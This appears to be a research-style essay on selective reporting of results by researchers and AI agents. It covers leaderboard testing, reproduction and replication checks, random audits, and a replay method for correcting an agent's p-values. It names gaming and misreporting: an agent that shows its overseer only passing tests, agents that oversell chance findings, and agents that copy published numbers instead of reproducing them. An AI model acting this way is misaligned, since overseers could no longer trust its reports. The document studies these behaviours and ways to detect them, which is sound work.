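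Luck alone probably can't produce a gain that large. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65. The two identical copies that Singh and colleagues entered on the site differed by 17 points. Very roughly, since this is only one pair, that suggests luck produces a standard deviation of about 15, and a gain of about 23 points for the best of ten. The rest of the simulated gain would come from real differences between variants. If the developer releases the winning variant, that part of its score is deserved, although the variant may be better only at pleasing the site's voters.

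The main change since then is the "provisional" label that the site's operator announced in its reply. A developer who tests exactly ten models, as in the simulation, would not get the label. There is little public evidence on whether private testing has become less common. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) still relies on Singh and colleagues' 2025 findings to criticise such rankings.

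Researchers who study AI agents can also search for favorable results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* lists choices such as the wording of the prompt, the version of the model, when to retry a failed run and how to interpret the answers. Together these can produce thousands of defensible configurations. A finding may appear to hold across many models and conditions only because the researcher kept the ones where it did. The p-hacking experiments described above also studied AI agents, so some of their striking numbers may partly reflect which prompts the researchers kept.

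### Searching for a user or for the agent's own aim

When an agent searches on a user's behalf, the user is the sender and the agent reduces the effort each trial takes. An agent with its own aim is itself the sender, and the human who oversees it is the receiver. For example, an agent whose aim was to get its code approved might run many tests and show its overseer only those the code passed.

There is good evidence that AI agents can search for favorable results when they analyse data. It includes thousands of controlled runs and a company's record of real requests, but none of it measures how often this happens in ordinary use.

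These studies provide almost no evidence that agents search for favorable results to serve aims of their own. In every experiment, the preferred direction came from the prompt, and the agent gained nothing from the result. Miao and colleagues come closest, because nobody asked their agents to support a particular answer. But they did assign the agents a belief, and an agent can act out an assigned belief without having any aim beyond following its prompt.

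A few anecdotes describe agents overselling results without being told which result to favor. In Kucharski's *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the user asked Claude Code whether a dataset of 100 people contained any interesting patterns. It compared all the pairs of variables and reported the strongest significant link, between more education and fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). If the dataset had ten variables, and so 45 pairs, pure noise would produce at least one p-value that low 58% of the time if the pairs were independent. But the agent said that it had searched all the pairs, so a careful reader could allow for this. *outrunning your headlights* complains that Claude wants to write a paper whenever a technique reduces a model's training error by 0.001. Both cases suggest that the agents were eager to find something, but neither shows an agent favoring a result because of what the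 agent would gain.

A proper test would vary what the agent stands to gain, keep the user's request the same, and log every analysis. This would help show whether the agent searches only because the user wants a certain result or has its own reason to prefer that result. In the first case, a receiver can rerun the analysis with a neutral prompt. In the second, a neutral prompt won't remove the agent's reason, and other copies of the same model may share it.

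## What can a receiver learn by replicating or rerunning the work?

A receiver who can't see how long a sender searched can still test the claim on new data. A favorable result from new data is equally strong evidence however many trials the sender hid, provided the receiver would also have heard about an unfavorable one. Checks that reuse the sender's data are easier, but each misses some of the selection.

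| Check | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same code on the same data (reproducibility) | Published numbers that the data and code don't produce | All selective reporting |
| Run other analyses on the same data (robustness) | A result that depends on an unusual specification | Luck in the data, and hidden trials |
| Collect new data (replicability) | Luck, and selection that took advantage of it | Errors that both studies share |
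| Run the analyst again on altered data | An analysis chosen because of its result | Bias in the data, and selection before the analyst started |

The names in brackets follow *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, the Center for Open Science's announcement about SCORE, a program that drew claims from 3,900 social science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Running the analyst again has no standard name. It became practical only with AI agents, which can start over with no memory of the first attempt.

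### Running the same code

A firm that ran three trials and published only the one that worked can safely share that trial's data and code. Rerunning the code will reproduce the published result whether the claim is true or false, so the rerun has a likelihood ratio of 1. It can only expose published numbers that don't follow from the data.

In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Gay, Miske and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 papers and found that researchers had shared usable data for 24% of them. They checked 143 papers and reproduced the published results exactly for 53.6%. The share rises to 73.5% if it includes papers whose results came within 15% of the published effect or 0.05 of the published p-value.

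Reproduction rates depend very much on which data a check starts from. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project in which 67 teams checked 64 recent articles from one journal. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of articles from the final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. Researchers exclude observations and construct variables to produce the final dataset, so a check that starts there can't reveal how they did so.

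AI agents can now do much of this work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) on 221 tasks based on the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, and Codex for 36%. Much of the difference arose because Claude Code always managed to install missing software and fix broken file paths. Developers have since released stronger versions of both agents.

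These rates don't measure how much published research is reproducible, because Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that they had already reproduced by hand, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognized all ten impossible tasks when they saw only the data and code. When they could also read the paper, Claude Code recognized 63% and Codex 90%, and the agents tended to copy the missing numbers from the paper. When the prompt also asked for results close to the published ones, Claude Code recognized 70% and Codex 60%. Ten tasks are a small sample, but a receiver can prevent this copying by withholding the published results from the agent that checks them.

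### Running other analyses

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) reanalyzed published data to check the results. Of the significant estimates, 72% stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of the published one. More experienced teams found less robustness, so the result of a reanalysis depends partly on who does it.

The result of a rerun can also depend on what the checker wants. Fa and Culjak gave two AI agents the same American health survey and required both to use defensible methods. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no connection. The agent looking for a link found that an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The agent looking for no link found that the same increase went with a score 0.005 points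 higher (p = 0.855). A checker who shared the original researcher's hopes could have confirmed either result.

### Letting the receiver choose at random

Sekeres studies a random audit, in which an editor picks the analyses. The hypothesis and a finite set of reasonable tests are fixed before anyone sees results. The researcher submits a paper, and the editor then draws r tests from the set at random. If y of them are favorable, Bayes' rule gives:

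posterior odds = prior odds × (β/α)^y × ((1 − β)/(1 − α))^(r − y)

In the running example, the editor should therefore accept the claim if more tests are favorable than unfavorable.

An audit of r tests can at best find all r favorable, so its likelihood ratio can't exceed (β/α)^r. With three tests the limit is 64, which would raise the belief from 0.3 to 0.965. The researcher's search doesn't weaken this evidence, whereas three favorable tests that the researcher had picked from 20 would raise the belief only to 0.351.

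| Tests the editor draws | Chance of accepting a false claim, or of refusing a true one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 11 | 1.2% |
| 21 | 0.1% |

Errors fall exponentially as the audit gets longer. A false claim passes only if at least half of the tests come out favorable, when on average a fifth would. Each extra test makes that much luck less likely by about the same factor. If the editor requires a share λ of the tests to be favorable, the chance that a false claim passes is roughly e^(−rD), where:

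D = λ ln(λ/α) + (1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/(1 − α))

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, D is 0.223, so in a long audit each extra test multiplies the chance of error by about 0.8. The number of analyses the researcher tried doesn't appear in the formula.

Sekeres assumes that the tests are independent and calls this assumption a failing of the analysis. When the tests all use one dataset, a random audit removes the selection but not the chance error they share, so the error rate levels off well above zero.

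An audit is also uninformative if the researcher defines the set of reasonable tests after seeing the results. Suppose a claim is false and 20 of 100 possible analyses favor it. If the researcher declares that only those 20 are reasonable, every test in the audit will favor the claim. After three tests, the editor will assign the claim a probability of 0.965, although that result was guaranteed. Sekeres therefore wants the set fixed in advance. It should be broad enough to include the alternatives a skeptical reader would ask for, and narrow enough that every test is about the same claim.

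### Collecting new data

Suppose a sender has searched for so long that reporting a favorable result provides no evidence for the claim, so the receiver's probability for it stays at 0.3. The receiver then runs one new trial and will see the result whether or not it is favorable. The sender's hidden failures don't affect that trial's chance of success, so a favorable result has its full likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability to 0.632, as a single honestly reported trial would.

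If the original result still provides some evidence, the receiver multiplies its likelihood ratio by the replication's. One success from a sender who could run up to three trials raises the receiver's belief to 0.466, and a successful replication then raises it to 0.777.

Requiring replication also reduces the sender's expected gain from searching. When one success is enough for acceptance, each trial of a false claim is worth 0.2V to the sender. If the receiver accepts only after a successful replication, each trial is worth only 0.04V, because a success on a false claim has a 20% chance of replicating. A trial of a true claim is still worth 0.64V.

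Replication also makes a sender who doesn't know the truth give up sooner. If a trial costs 0.1V, this sender keeps going until a trial succeeds when there is no replication, but quits after one failure when the receiver always replicates, because the next trial has only a 9.8% chance of producing a success that then replicates. The original success again supports a belief of 0.632, its face value, and a successful replication raises the belief to 0.873.

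But once the sender has stopped searching, the original success is persuasive by itself, so the receiver has a reason to skip the replication and save the money. If senders expect this, they will go back to searching. The receiver therefore has to commit to replicating, or at least do it often. If each trial costs 0.1V, a receiver who withdraws acceptance after a failed replication has to replicate at least 62.5% of claims to deter a sender who knows the claim is false.

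Penalizing failed replications also discourages searching. Suppose a failed replication damages the sender's reputation by the equivalent of V/4. If the receiver always replicates, a success on a false claim is worth 0.2V − 0.8 × V/4 = 0, so the sender gains nothing by searching for one, even when trials are free.

### What weakens a replication

The table starts from a belief of 0.3 and compares the clean replication above with three weaker ones.

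| Replication | Belief if it succeeds | Belief if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Power of 0.8, reported either way | 0.632 | 0.097 |
| Power of 0.4, reported either way | 0.462 | 0.243 |
| Up to three attempts, with any success reported | 0.466 | 0.007 |
| Half of false claims rest on a flaw that guarantees success | 0.364 | 0.176 |

A replication with low power changes the receiver's belief less, whether it succeeds or fails. Replicators often end up with low power when they base their sample size on the published effect, because selection has usually exaggerated that effect.

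Replicators can also be selective. A laboratory that wants to support a colleague's claim can repeat the study three times and report only the success, which a receiver should then discount as much as the original. Similarly, a critic can publish only failures.

Errors shared with the original study do the most to weaken the evidence from a successful replication. If a questionnaire measures the wrong thing, it will do so again in a new sample, even if the sample is large and the results are honestly reported. A replication that uses a different method is less likely to share the original's errors, but a failure is then harder to interpret because the new method may be at fault.

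### How often published findings replicate

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant effect, but only 36% of the replications found one, and the replicated effects were on average about half as large as the originals. Psychology's problems drew wide attention at the time, but SCORE has since found similar replication rates in other social sciences (Dolan, 2026, *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*).

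*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports SCORE's replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when each paper counted equally. For another 9.7% of papers, the replications gave a significant result in a different direction or pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

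This drop contrasts with the reanalyses of existing data, in which the median effect was 99% of the published one. We would expect this contrast if much of the exaggeration came from luck in the original data, because a reanalysis uses the same data. But the two projects covered different sets of papers, and true effects can differ between populations, so these differences may also contribute.

More than half of the claims may have been true, because a replication can miss a real effect that is smaller than the original estimate. The replications had a median power of 99.6%, but only to detect an effect as large as the original. A sample that gives 99.6% power to detect a correlation of 0.25 has about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10. If false claims replicate 2.5% of the time, a success rate of 49% could mean that half of all claims are true and replicate 95% of the time, or that four-fifths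 are true and replicate 60% of the time.

The replication rate also depends on how success is measured. The SCORE researchers applied 13 measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Some methods combined the two studies and corrected for bias in the original. They rejected the hypothesis of no effect for 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method.

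The sample wasn't fully random either. SCORE began with 1,500 eligible papers, but researchers chose which to replicate based on their interests and resources, starting only 198 replications and completing 164. The project also retested only positive results, so the effects would have shrunk somewhat even without misconduct.

### Running the analyst again

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of a job program that had no effect on any outcome, with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two dates. They then asked AI agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, compared with 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 98% for GPT-6-Luna.

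The prompt encouraged the agents to compare outcomes, dates and groups, so these rates don't apply to an agent given one test to run. Three of the four agents corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing somewhere in the report, but at most a quarter of the reports gave the corrected p-value in the opening, where a busy reader would look.

An agent's own correction is also unreliable because it depends on which tests the agent happened to run. In one application, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When it repeated the task on parts of the same data, it counted between 6 and 194 tests.

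Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure how strongly the agent's choice depends on the result. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent analyzes the full dataset, reports a p-value, u, and saves the code for its chosen analysis.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the saved code on each. A subsample is favorable if its p-value is u or less.
3. The researcher resets the agent and gives it the original prompt with one subsample at a time, some favorable and some not.
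4. The researcher records how often the agent chooses the same analysis again. Call this share a₁ for favorable subsamples and a₀ for the others.

The corrected p-value is:

u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

Suppose the agent reports a p-value of 0.02, and in the replays it chooses the same analysis on 40 of 100 favorable subsamples and on 10 of 100 others. Imagine 10,000 new datasets with no real effect. By chance, this analysis would produce a p-value of 0.02 or less on 200 of them, and the agent would report it for 80 of those. The agent would also report it for 980 of the other 9,800. So among the 1,060 datasets for which the agent reports this analysis, 80 have a p-value that low, or 7.5%, which makes the corrected p-value 0.075.

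The selection multiplier, here 3.8, is the ratio of the corrected p-value to the original. If the agent had chosen the analysis equally often in both groups, the multiplier would be 1 and the p-value would stay at 0.02.

### What the replays found

In the simulated job trials, the correction lowered GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three published studies, which Gunsilius and colleagues altered so that the treatment had no effect, it lowered the rate from 97.1% to 5.9%. The median multiplier was 19 in the simulated trials and 15 in the altered studies.

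Part of this success comes from treating a finding as non-significant when the method has no estimate, which happened in 19 of 99 simulated trials because the agent never chose its original analysis again. The correction also misses real effects. When the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the effect 78.8% of the time, and the corrected test detected it 49.5% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99.0% and 87.9%.

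Gunsilius and colleagues also applied the method to David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding about New Jersey's minimum-wage increase. It reported a gain of about three employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). In the replays, it chose this analysis for 12.6% of favorable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. The upper bound, which allows for the limited number of replays, was 0.052, just above the 5% significance threshold.

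Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00 on the same task because it usually refused to lead with the most significant result, but it reported false positives in 74% of the job trials. So an agent's restraint on one task does not reliably predict its behavior on another.

Rerunning an experiment can also test findings about AI agents. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration. With Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original experiment, the two groups again reached opposing results, with average z-scores 4.5 apart. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the gap was at most 0.4 and in the opposite direction to the assigned beliefs. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found no effect in their study of newer models, which may therefore be due to the models as well as the task. But GPT-6-Luna, whose results did not follow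 its assigned belief, also found something in 98% of the empty job trials.

### What the method requires

The main cost is rerunning the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues used 240 to 640 replays per finding in the simulations with agents and 3,000 for the minimum-wage study. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for their agents, those replays would cost very roughly $400 to $1,100 per finding in the simulations and $5,000 for the minimum-wage study.

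The method requires the chosen analysis to have a valid p-value on its own, so it can't correct a biased analysis. The agent must describe its work accurately and recognize when two analyses match. People or other units in the data must be independent of one another, which rules out most time series. The agent must also choose the original analysis often enough for its frequency to be measurable from the replays, which is unlikely after a request as vague as "find me something interesting".

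It is harder to check whether the agent selects the same way on a subsample as on the full dataset. The subsamples have to be small, often a tenth of the data, so that they don't all reproduce the chance patterns in the full dataset. But a pattern that influences the agent's choice in the full dataset may be too faint to notice in a tenth of it. The correction can then be too small, and running more replays won't fix that.

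Finally, the user must have written the prompt without looking at the data. A user who has already searched can write a prompt that asks for the winning analysis by name. The agent will then choose that analysis on every subsample, so the multiplier will be 1 and the p-value will not be corrected. A receiver can prevent this by writing the prompt and running the agent themselves.
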